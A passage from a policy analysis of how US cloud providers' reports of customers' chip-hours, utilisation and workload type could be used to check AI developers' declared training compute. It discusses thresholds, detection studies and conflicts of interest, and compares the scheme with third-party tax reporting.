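The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that Commerce could not lawfully set a numerical reporting threshold by interpretive rule. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a draft and take comments before it creates binding duties, but exempts rules that only interpret existing duties. A number that determines who must report looks like a new duty, and Commerce called its future determination "binding". Commerce could reply that AI changes quickly and that Order 14110 told it to update the conditions as necessary. That is a good reason to shorten the comment period but does not justify skipping it. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) counts 522 submissions on the proposal as a whole, but Commerce never had to answer this or the other objections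 in a final rule.

### What 10^26 operations would catch now

BSA suggested applying the duty only to foreign customers with access to a large, defined amount of compute, such as the order's 10^26 operations. It conceded that this would miss powerful smaller models. That gap matters more now than it did in 2024. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. A foreign developer that trained as efficiently could reach the same level on an American cloud without triggering a report under a 10^26 threshold.

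Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, similarly said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, and he expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because it believes it trains models more efficiently. Companies rarely ask for rules that would affect them more than their competitors, which makes his statement more credible, though Anthropic also benefits commercially from a reputation for efficiency.

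Outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute, and Anthropic's own statement is still their only evidence for the lower figure. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon and Google, and their records could be used to check that figure. The 2024 proposal would not have required either provider to report these runs, because Anthropic is an American company.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the disclosed figure includes training after pre-training, and called it bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure's word "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26. A threshold at that level would probably still catch the biggest runs, but it would miss many models that regulators care about.

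The Bureau of Industry and Security suggested counting only pre-training, which would miss even more. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate artificial training data and to teach models to reason after pre-training. The proposal's definition of a training run already includes later training, so the threshold should count it too.

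Lowering the threshold has a drawback, because more models pass it every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The true number could be lower if public estimates of compute are too high for other developers, as they were for Anthropic. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

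That is a serious problem for a law that imposes expensive safety duties on every model above the threshold, but a much smaller one for a cloud report. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds to pick out models for notification and closer scrutiny, and leaving decisions about safety measures to later evaluations. A cloud report is a notification of this kind. Even 306 models would produce a manageable number of reports, since developers train many of them on their own chips or on clouds outside the United States.

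For checking declarations, the threshold should be lower than 10^25 operations, because the developers most worth checking are those that claim to have stayed just below that figure. A threshold of 10^26 would also leave regulators without a cloud report on any run between the two figures, although the developer would owe Brussels a declaration. Commerce could set the threshold at about 3 × 10^24 operations and express it in rented chip-hours. At the assumed 40 percent utilisation, that is roughly two million hours on an H100, or a little over $4 million at $2 an hour. Some customers who rent that much only run finished models, and BSA warned that providers can't distinguish them from customers who train models. Reporting them would add some paperwork for the provider, and Commerce could set those reports aside.

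## What a provider can measure about a customer's computation

Providers could easily apply a threshold in rented chip-hours. To corroborate a developer's declaration, they would also need to know how many operations the chips performed and whether they were used to train a model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines whether providers can find this out without looking at a customer's code or data. Drawing on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers, it concludes that this is probably feasible for large workloads.

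### Billing records, infrastructure signals and content

Billing records cover the machines a customer rented, the chips in them, the data center and the hours of use. A customer would find it hard to falsify these records because the provider allocates the machines.

Infrastructure signals are the measurable effects of a workload on the equipment that runs it. They include power draw, network traffic and readings from hardware counters, which are circuits in a chip that count events such as instructions executed or reads from memory. Providers use these signals to find faults and run their clusters efficiently. Customers can alter the signals by changing their software, but this usually slows the workload.

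Providers normally don't look at a customer's content, meaning its code, data and model weights. Their terms generally let them look only with the customer's permission, to keep the cluster running, or when the law compels them.

The table follows the catalogue by Heim and colleagues, with the location of the data center added.

| Record | What it reveals | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
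|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and how they are connected | The largest workload the customer could run | Yes | Hardly |
| Hours of use | A ceiling on total operations | Yes | Hardly |
| Data center | Where the work took place | Yes | Hardly |
| Data entering and leaving the cluster | Whether outside machines or users took part | Yes; some providers bill for it | Yes, probably with slower work |
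| Power draw | Whether the chips were busy, and roughly with what | Often | Yes, at substantial cost |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines worked together, and in what pattern | Often | Yes, possibly at substantial cost |
| Hardware counters | How hard the chips worked | Sometimes | Yes, probably with slower work |
| Code, data and weights | The model itself and how it learned | No | Not applicable |

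### From an invoice to a number of operations

A provider can use the earlier formula to estimate a customer's compute from its invoice, multiplying the chips and hours by the chips' peak rate and an assumed utilisation. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second. At full utilisation, the chips would perform 1.73 × 10^26 operations. At 40 percent they would perform about 6.9 × 10^25, and at 60 percent about 1.04 × 10^26. The invoice is for 48 million chip-hours in every case, but at 40 percent the customer stays below a 10^26 threshold and at 60 percent it crosses it.

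The customer would cross the threshold of 10^26 operations at 58 percent utilisation. That is high for a large training run, so a regulator could reasonably guess that this one stayed below the threshold, but couldn't establish it from the invoice alone. The uncertainty matters much less when the threshold is far from the likely total. To stay below 10^25 operations, the customer would have to use less than 6 percent of the capacity it was paying for. At $2 per chip-hour, the invoice comes to $96 million, and few customers would waste most of that. If all the machines were used for a single run, the invoice would be almost enough to show that the run exceeded 10^25 operations.

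The peak rate is uncertain because a chip works faster on numbers with fewer bits, and the provider can't tell from the invoice which number format the customer used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak of Nvidia's A100 as 19.5 trillion operations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. If the 10^15 in the example is a 16-bit rate and the customer trains with 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, the ceiling rises to 3.5 × 10^26.

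Heim and colleagues calculated that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation, which implies a peak rate of roughly 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. With a peak rate of 10^15, the formula gives only about 38,000 chips. Two providers could therefore report quite different totals for identical contracts unless the regulator prescribes a peak rate for each type of chip and number format.

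A provider can use infrastructure data to narrow the estimate. Power records show when rented chips were idle, for example during repairs. If all 20,000 chips were idle for 15 of the 100 days and ran at 60 percent utilisation for the rest, the total falls to 8.8 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold. Hardware counters can replace the assumed utilisation with a measured one. If the provider could establish that utilisation was between 45 and 55 percent, it would know that the customer performed between 7.8 × 10^25 and 9.5 × 10^25 operations.

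The provider needs detailed readings from the chips, such as the activity of the units that multiply matrices. The "GPU utilization" that Nvidia's standard monitoring tool displays is the share of time during which any program was running on the chip. It can stay near 100 percent while the chip does arithmetic at a third of its peak rate, so using it in the formula would greatly overstate the total. Even a perfect count is only an upper limit for one training run, since the customer may also have used the chips for tests and other work.

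Power draw is a poor substitute for counters. In experiments on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy needed for one operation varied about 25-fold with the number format, the data and other conditions. In the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. That figure fell to 5.9 percent when the verifier had much more information and could, for instance, rerun the declared work. A provider should therefore use power to check whether chips were busy, not to count their operations.

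### One large run or many small ones

A customer could divide 20,000 chips among twenty research teams, each training its own model. At 60 percent utilisation, each team would perform only about 5 × 10^24 operations, although the company's total would exceed 10^26. To attribute operations to a single run, the provider has to know which chips worked together.

A provider can use network traffic to work out which chips are running the same job, as *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) showed. The paper, from Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes a program for diagnosing slow training jobs on a platform whose customers don't disclose how they set up their jobs. The platform's network switches record when each transfer starts, how long it lasts, how large it is, and which chips send and receive the data. The program links every pair of chips that exchange data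 and merges the links into groups. Chips inside one machine can communicate without using a switch, so the program also merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines, and each resulting group is one job.

During training, the chips work through a batch of data and exchange their results in a burst before starting the next batch. The program can then use the timing of these bursts of traffic to reconstruct when each training step began and ended.

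In the paper's evaluation, one minute of traffic was enough to identify every job correctly, and the reconstructed timelines were accurate to within 0.3 percent. The program has been in use since October 2024 on a platform with hundreds of internal users and partner organizations. This is strong evidence that a provider can separate a customer's jobs in daily operation without seeing any code, but weaker evidence that it can recognise training, because the platform exists for training and the program didn't have to distinguish it from other work. The platform's users also had no reason to hide anything. A run that stopped and restarted on other machines might look like two jobs, so the provider would still have to add up related jobs under the same account.

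### Training or serving users

The main alternative to training is inference, in which a finished model answers users' requests. A large AI service may use as many chips as a training run, so a provider can't tell the two apart from chip-hours alone.

Training and inference leave different physical traces. In inference, data passes forward through the model once. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. It then updates the parameters. This cycle repeats at fairly regular intervals, whereas users' requests arrive irregularly.

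Heim and colleagues cited MIT research in which classifiers told ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 workloads. They doubted that providers would do as well, because the researchers had mostly produced the workloads themselves, on a few types of hardware. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when an error can mean reporting an innocent customer to the government.

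In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a wider range of work. They recorded nine standard readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their data covered 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine models of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. A random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly labelled about 3 percent of the other work as training. It also worked well on types of chip missing from its training data, which matters because providers keep buying new ones.

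An outside inspector could measure the current a chip draws instead of trusting the chip's own readings. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. Parameter updates were especially easy to recognise. Such a probe might be useful to an inspector who distrusts the provider, but a provider that already controls the machine has little need for one.

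*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of training. The operator declares what work a chip will do, the verifier records the chip's supply current during that work, and a program later raises an alarm if the current looks different from the recording. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. The method can fail, sometimes without warning, if the original recording is incomplete or corrupt. It suits cloud providers well because they could ask large customers to declare their workloads and then check the declarations automatically, as Heim and colleagues had suggested.

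The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate 20,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. A provider would have to combine the signals from many chips and investigate only when a large group appeared to be training at the same time. This should be feasible, since a run that matters to a regulator uses thousands of chips for weeks.

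A provider can look for signs of training in the power use of a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a program that looks for the regular rhythm of training steps, about one a second, and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A meter that takes two readings a second would be enough. But the tests used only simulated power data, and because the program detects only the rhythm, other work with a similar cycle also sets it off.

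None of these experiments involved a training run on thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari's largest tests used eight chips, and the two studies of supply current used one. Larger runs may well be easier to recognise, because the chips must constantly exchange data. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests on several chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of training, even when they had disguised it. A provider would still have to test any classifier on its own clusters before using it to decide which customers to report.

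### Models that generate their own training data

Reinforcement learning has made training harder to distinguish from inference. Developers widely use this method to teach models to reason. A model produces many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make good answers more likely. The updated model then produces new answers. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the compute into generating answers, scoring them and updating the model.

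Generating answers can take most of the time in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured 49 percent of the average training step for one workload and 58 percent for another with longer chains of reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) found 84 percent for a coding model and 91 percent for a mathematics model, and more than 95 percent when the models could write longer answers. During this phase, the chips run the same kind of software that serves users, so a classifier using a few seconds of activity could easily misclassify it as serving a finished model.

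Generating answers during training can also make the provider's compute estimate too high. Under the usual rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per parameter to generate each piece of text and six to learn from it. If the developer trains on every generated piece once, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If generation also takes 58 percent of the time and learning takes the rest, the chips run about a quarter as fast during generation as during learning. With 40 percent utilisation during learning, the average for the run would be about 22 percent. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would then perform 3.9 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, rather than the 6.9 × 10^25 that a provider would report if it assumed 40 percent throughout.

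The 2024 proposed rule's definition of a training run probably covers the generation of answers during reinforcement learning. A final rule should say so explicitly, because otherwise a developer could leave out a quarter or more of the operations. It would also need to cover a developer that generates data with one model and trains another on it months later. In that case, the generation looks like ordinary inference to the provider, which cannot know what the customer will do with the text.

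Network traffic within a single run may help a provider tell whether the customer is generating text for training or for users. Text for training stays inside the cluster rather than being sent to users. The machines that generate it must also receive new parameters repeatedly, which a finished model doesn't need. The experiments on supply current don't show how well a provider could detect these patterns, since their training examples all used methods that learn from existing data.

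### Dedicated machines, encryption and disguise

Providers have fewer signals when they rent out bare machines, because they can't rely on counter readings that pass through the customer's operating system. Rahman and Tajdari assumed a customer that controls only its own programs, and they warn that their results hold only if the readings are trustworthy. The provider still controls the network and power supply and has its billing records. It could calculate the maximum number of operations and see which machines worked together, but it would have to assume the utilisation or ask the customer for it.

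Confidential computing keeps a customer's code and data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip. It is meant to shut out the provider, so the provider cannot inspect any content. On Nvidia's H100, the full version of this mode also disables the performance counters. A regulator that relied on counters would therefore learn least about the customers that protect their models best, even though regulators want AI developers to guard their models against theft.

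Customers may also disguise training as other work, and classifiers do worse on unfamiliar disguises. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught between 43 and 87 percent of the hardest cases. Gargiulo and Kulp's caught at least 99 percent for three of the four disguises they tried. For the fourth, it caught between 48 and 88 percent, which rose to at least 98 percent when they added a rule designed for that disguise. The researchers chose the disguises themselves, and a developer with more time and money might find better ones.

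Disguising training takes more compute, however. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a customer would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same result. According to small-scale training tests by Kimpson and colleagues, an operator would need 93 to 267 percent more compute to evade the building-level meter most effectively. The meter would still detect at least 87 percent of such runs over a day of simulated power data.

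A customer that hides training from a classifier therefore makes itself more conspicuous in the billing records. This is a good reason to choose which customers a provider reports by their chip-hours, and to use classifiers only to add detail. If the provider could drop a customer from its reports whenever a classifier found inference, a customer could avoid being reported by successfully disguising its training as inference. A large customer that claims to be serving users should have to support the claim with other evidence, such as the volume of data leaving the cluster.

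### Customers' secrets

The main objection to these measurements is that providers would be studying work that customers pay them to protect. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) answers that providers already bill in chip-hours, which they can convert into operations, so oversight based on existing usage data requires no sacrifice of privacy. This is largely right for the ceiling on operations, but less convincing for utilisation and the type of workload, because the provider would have to analyse, on the government's behalf, technical data that it now keeps for maintenance.

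Rahman and Tajdari argue that their readings also preserve privacy, because power and temperature reveal nothing directly about a customer's code, data or weights. That seems fair for nine readings a second apart, but more detailed signals can reveal a lot. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the structure of AI models and even their weights. The Huawei program infers how a customer divides a model among its chips from network records alone, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that customers keep this secret. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic and also develop their own AI models, so the company analysing the signals may be the customer's competitor.

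Heim and colleagues reply that oversight would affect only a few large companies, and that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect people's data much more strictly than companies'. They suggest that providers set clear limits in their terms of service, keep detailed records to themselves, and in some cases report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The small number of companies is a reason not to worry about mass surveillance, but it doesn't ease the worry about trade secrets, because those few companies have the most valuable ones.

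Reporting only suspected violations would protect secrets better but corroborate declarations poorly, since a regulator needs figures for honest developers too. A better compromise would be for the provider to report the chip-hours, the measured utilisation, the probable type of work and a range for the total operations, but not the underlying signals. A separate team, barred from sharing anything with the provider's own AI developers, could do the analysis. It should collect the signals only for customers above the chip-hour threshold and keep them for a fixed period in case the regulator or the customer disputes the result.

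Confidential computing might eventually give a stronger answer. The protected part of a chip can sign a statement about the work it has done, which a provider or regulator can verify without seeing the code or data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes collecting measurements in this protected hardware so that others can trust their source. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and that work on proving how much compute a training run consumed was at an early stage. If the techniques mature, customers who refuse to let a provider read their counters could give it a signed total instead, which the provider could compare with the ceiling from its own invoice.

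## Matching the cloud's report with the developer's declaration

A developer's declaration gives a number of operations for a model, while a provider's report describes a customer, some machines and some dates. To compare the two, a regulator has to establish that they cover the same company, period and work, and convert them to the same unit.

### What has to agree

The declaration names the model's developer, while the report names the holder of the cloud account. In the earlier example, these are a French parent and its Delaware subsidiary, which may have different names and registration numbers. A large developer may also have several accounts, perhaps one for research and another for its products. The regulator should therefore add up all of a corporate group's accounts before comparing the reports with the declaration. The easiest way is to make the developer list its accounts in the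 declaration. In AGORA's copy of the 2024 proposed rule, the payment details that a provider must report can include a "customer identifier", which the developer could also give in its list. The regulator could then easily spot any large account in the group that is missing from the list.

The dates matter because a rental usually starts before a training run and ends after it. A cluster of 15,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, can perform up to 1.3 × 10^24 operations a day. If the regulator counts ten days too many, it overstates the run's maximum possible compute by 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the EU's threshold. Both the provider and the developer should give the actual start and end dates, and the provider should break down its chip-hours by day.

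The regulator can convert chip-hours into operations using the chips' peak rate and utilisation, but developers may count operations in different ways. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. If it recalculates all of them, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter for each piece of text, instead of the usual six. A developer that counts only six would declare a quarter less than the chips performed, without intending to deceive. The regulator has to specify which count it wants.

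The hardest thing to agree on is what counts as part of a training run. The invoice covers everything the customer did on the machines, including tests and abandoned attempts, while the declaration may cover only the final run. Egan and Heim note that developing a model could take two to four times as much compute as training it. An honest developer's invoice could therefore imply several times as much compute as the developer declared. The 2024 proposed rule defines a training run broadly and doesn't specify which processes make up a single run.

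A better approach would be to require the developer to account for all its chip-hours, divided among the declared run, other training, serving users and idle time. The regulator could then check that these add up to the total the cloud provider reported.

### Foreign customers and domestic declarations

Even a good matching procedure would have had few pairs of reports and declarations to compare in the United States, because Order 14110 placed the duty to declare mostly on American companies, while the proposed cloud reports covered only foreign persons. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, providers would have had to verify an American customer's identity only if a foreign beneficial owner joined the account or the customer resold part of it to a foreign person. A foreign developer with no American presence would have appeared in a cloud report without having to declare anything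 to the US government.

The two duties overlapped only for companies that were partly American and partly foreign. If a French company's Delaware subsidiary developed a model itself, it would have had to declare the model because the subsidiary was American, and the cloud rule would have covered its account because its owner was French. The same would have been true of an American start-up if an investor living in Paris owned a quarter of it. Such companies are a small minority of developers, and the cloud provider would have had to discover the foreign owner to know that the rule applied.

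The nationality filter made sense for a rule about foreign hackers, and it kept the rule within IEEPA, which covers foreign interests. It serves no purpose in checking declarations, since an American developer can understate its compute as easily as a French one. It also makes mistakes about ownership more serious. Under the 2024 proposal, a foreign developer that passed as American would not have been reported at all. If providers had to report every large customer, the report would name the wrong owner but still give the regulator the chip-hours.

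### Proposals that cover every large customer

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that identity checks should depend on how much compute a customer uses, whatever its nationality. They suggested an initial threshold at the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2, then leading models. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. This cutoff would prevent a customer from finishing a large run while the provider was still waiting for its documents, which the 2024 proposal might have allowed.

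A threshold that brings legal duties gives developers a reason to stop just below it, and those developers' declarations most need checking. Egan and Heim expected few customers to end up near the threshold, because most would use either far less compute or far more, so an uncertain estimate would rarely matter. This was reasonable when only a handful of companies trained models of that size.

Providers would report only customers that fit a "high-risk" profile, such as those on a sanctions list, those with unclear funding, or those asking for much more compute than leading models need, so a declaration would not always have a report to match. For an ordinary American developer, the provider would keep records but send nothing to the government. Requiring a report on every customer above the threshold would be a small step, since the provider would already have the necessary information.

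Egan and Heim recommended an executive order as the legal basis. IEEPA would be a weak basis for an order covering purely American customers. A president might instead try the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to require declarations from developers. A law passed by Congress or a state would be more secure.

California's legislature passed such a bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Besides its better-known safety duties for developers, the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have placed duties on anyone operating a computing cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. These duties would have applied whenever a customer, American or foreign, used enough compute to train a "covered model". Until 2027, that meant mainly a model trained with more than 10^26 operations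 at a cost of over $100 million, calculated at average cloud prices.

The operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. Each time the customer returned for a similar amount of compute, the operator had to validate the information and repeat the assessment. It also had to be able to shut down the customer's training promptly. Operators had to keep their records for seven years, while the federal proposal required two years for identity records. The longer period would have been much more useful in a dispute about an old model.

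However, the bill was a weak check on declared compute. It did not require operators to record chip-hours or estimate operations, and the state's Attorney General would have seen their records only on request. Developers would have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of first using or releasing a covered model, but the statement did not have to include a compute figure. The Attorney General could have found developers that had failed to file by comparing the customers that operators had flagged with the companies that had filed statements, but could not have used this comparison to check the size of a run.

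Operators also faced small penalties of at most $50,000 for a first violation, while a run of 10^26 operations would bring in about $138 million at $2 per chip-hour. The cost condition created another gap, because at 40 percent utilisation such a run would cost less than $100 million once the price fell below about $1.44 per chip-hour, and the model would no longer be covered. California's later law, SB 53, contains no duties for cluster operators.

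### A worked comparison

Suppose that a regulator has both accounts. A developer declares a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, and its provider billed it for 15,000 chips for 120 days. Each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second. The most the chips could have performed is:

15,000 × 10^15 × 120 × 86,400 ≈ 1.56 × 10^26 operations

Dividing the declared figure by this ceiling gives an implied utilisation of 32 percent. Large training runs often achieve between 30 and 50 percent, so the declaration is plausible.

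Suppose the developer also performed 2 × 10^25 undeclared operations on the same chips, perhaps to train a second model. The true utilisation would be 45 percent, which is just as plausible. The invoice would be the same in both cases, so the regulator could not use it to tell which had happened.

The table shows what the regulator could infer if the developer had declared other figures for the same rental.

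| Declared operations | Implied utilisation | Reasonable inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The developer must explain what the chips were doing |
| 9 × 10^24 | 6% | Almost certainly incomplete, unless the chips mostly did other work |
| 2 × 10^25 | 13% | Doubtful; the developer should account for the remaining hours |
| 5 × 10^25 | 32% | Plausible |
| 7 × 10^25 | 45% | Plausible |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 77% | Too high for these chips; some of the work probably took place elsewhere |
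| 1.7 × 10^26 | 109% | Impossible on these chips at the assumed peak rate |

The comparison is most useful against a developer that declares nothing, because such a developer would struggle to explain an $86 million rental. It also works well against one that falsely claims to be far below a threshold. If this developer declared 9 × 10^24 operations to avoid the EU's duties, it would have to explain why it paid for so much capacity and used only 6 percent of it.

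An implied utilisation that is too high can also be informative. Developers rarely have a reason to exaggerate to a regulator, so a figure of 109 percent suggests that they either used a faster number format or trained partly on machines missing from the report. In the second case, the regulator would know to look for another cluster.

Moderate understatements are much harder to catch. The most a developer could hide is the ceiling multiplied by the highest plausible utilisation, minus the amount it declared. If the regulator accepts any utilisation up to 50 percent, this developer could hide about 2.8 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a second model at nearly three times the EU's threshold. A developer that rented and declared ten times as much could hide ten times as much, so the comparison is least precise, in absolute terms, for the largest developers.

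The invoice is also of little use for catching a developer that is slightly over a threshold. A developer that rents 3,000 of the same chips for 120 days has a ceiling of 3.1 × 10^25 operations. A true total of 1.1 × 10^25 implies 35 percent utilisation, and a false declaration of 9 × 10^24 implies 29 percent. The developer receives the same invoice as the regulator, so it can check beforehand that its false figure will look reasonable.

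Measuring utilisation would make the comparison much more precise. If the first developer's provider could show that average utilisation was between 30 and 34 percent, the chips could have performed at most 5.3 × 10^25 operations in total, so the developer could hide only about 3 × 10^24 beyond the 5 × 10^25 it declared. For the smaller rental, a similarly narrow measurement around 35 percent would show that the total had exceeded 10^25.

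Accurate dates help too. If the provider's records show that the declared run lasted only 80 of the 120 days, the ceiling for those days is 1.04 × 10^26 operations and the implied utilisation rises to 48 percent. That leaves little room for hidden work during the run, but the developer would have to explain what the chips did on the other 40 days, when they could easily have performed 2 × 10^25 operations.

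Even a perfectly accurate compute total from the cloud provider would not expose every false declaration about compute. A developer that used 1.8 × 10^25 operations on one model could declare two models of 9 × 10^24 each, both below the EU's threshold, and its total would still match the provider's. To detect the single run, the regulator would need records of which machines worked together and when. The regulator also can't use chip-hours to check what a developer declares about its training data or safety tests.

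A mismatch should lead to an inquiry rather than an immediate penalty, because innocent explanations are common. The regulator should first check the dates, the number format and the list of the company's accounts, in case some are missing. It should then ask the developer to account for its chip-hours, and ask the provider for measured utilisation if the explanation seems weak. If doubts remain, the regulator could inspect the developer's training logs, which record each step of a run. An honest developer should be able to settle most questions early, since it needs similar records to manage its costs.

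### How independent is the provider?

The 2024 proposal would have let a cloud provider report the customer's own estimate of the number of operations. In that case, a match with the developer's declaration would be little evidence that the declaration is accurate, because both figures would come from the developer. Independent estimates from different records should differ slightly, so a regulator should suspect copying if the two match to three digits.

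A harder problem is that some providers own part of their largest customers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held about 27 percent of the company, a stake worth about $135 billion, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic, according to court filings reported in March 2025, and that October it agreed to give Anthropic access to up to a million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Later investments may have changed these stakes, but any provider that is also a major shareholder has a conflict of interest.

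If a regulator restricts the customer, a provider that has invested in that customer may lose both rental income and part of the value of its investment. The maximum civil penalty in the 2024 proposal, twice the transaction's value, looks small by comparison. For the rental in the example, it would be about $173 million, or roughly 0.1 percent of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. The threat of prison for a willful violation is probably a better deterrent, because the employee who files the report has much less to gain from the customer's success than the company does.

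Falsifying chip-hours would also be risky because they determine the provider's revenue, which outside auditors check. To conceal a third of the hours in the example while still recording the full $86 million, the provider would have to claim that it charged $3 per chip-hour instead of $2, which a regulator that knew market prices might notice.

This safeguard is weaker when the provider has invested in the customer partly through cloud credits, as in one of the proposed rule's examples. The customer then pays with credits instead of cash, and the two companies agree on what a credit is worth. Reports should therefore state the machine hours used, however the customer paid for them, and disclose any stake the provider holds in the customer.

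A sympathetic provider could do more harm by misreporting utilisation. If it reported 32 percent when its counters showed 45, it would conceal the extra 2 × 10^25 operations in the example without changing any invoices. Auditors have no reason to check utilisation. A regulator should be able to inspect the underlying readings at random and compare them with the building's electricity use, which the utility meters separately. The comparison could expose a provider that reported busy chips as idle.

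Egan and Heim suggest rewarding employees who report violations, as US law already does for money laundering. They also note that American banks reported little under the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce its reporting requirements. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Cloud providers might behave similarly, so a regulator should be prepared to penalise a provider for a bad report even when the customer has done nothing wrong.

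### What tax authorities have learned

Nobody has tested whether cloud reports make developers' declarations more accurate, but tax authorities have long compared what people declare with what employers and banks report about them. Kleven and colleagues' *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (2011) describes the best-known experiment, which covered a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

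The audits found that people had evaded tax on 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported, compared with 37 percent of the income that they alone reported. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income, so the overall evasion rate was about 2 percent, and nearly seven-eighths of the evasion came from the other 5 percent of income. Previous audits and threatening letters made people declare more self-reported income, but did not change how much they declared of the income that third parties reported.

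American figures show a similar pattern. According to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), people misreport 1 percent of their wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. The rate is 6 percent for income with substantial third-party reporting but no withholding, such as interest and pensions. It reaches 55 percent for income with little or no third-party reporting, such as the profits of people who run their own small businesses. These figures are understatements minus overstatements, and they include honest mistakes. The IRS adjusts them for misreporting that its auditors probably missed.

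The rates come from audits for the tax years 2014 to 2016, which the IRS (2024) called its most recent set of completed audits when it published the projections. They don't seem to have been replaced since. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) still treats 2022 as the latest year with an estimate of total tax owed, and EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reported in November 2026 that the next update was overdue.

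These differences are large, but third-party reporting may not explain all of them. The Danish experiment randomised audits and letters, not third-party reports. Self-employed people may be more willing to cheat than employees, and business income is harder to calculate correctly, even for honest people, because it depends on expenses. Still, audits changed only self-reported income, which supports the view that third-party reports leave little room for evasion. It also suggests that regulators should concentrate their inspections on what the cloud reports don't cover.

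### Where the tax comparison fails

Cloud reports would probably improve declarations less than these figures suggest. The 1 percent rate for wages is the wrong benchmark because employers send part of each worker's pay to the government, and a cloud provider has nothing comparable to withhold. The 6 percent rate is a closer match, but a bank reports interest to the cent, so any understatement is visible. A cloud provider that reports only chip-hours is more like an employer that reports how many hours someone worked but not what they earned. In the worked example, the true total could be 56 percent higher than declared without making the invoice look odd.

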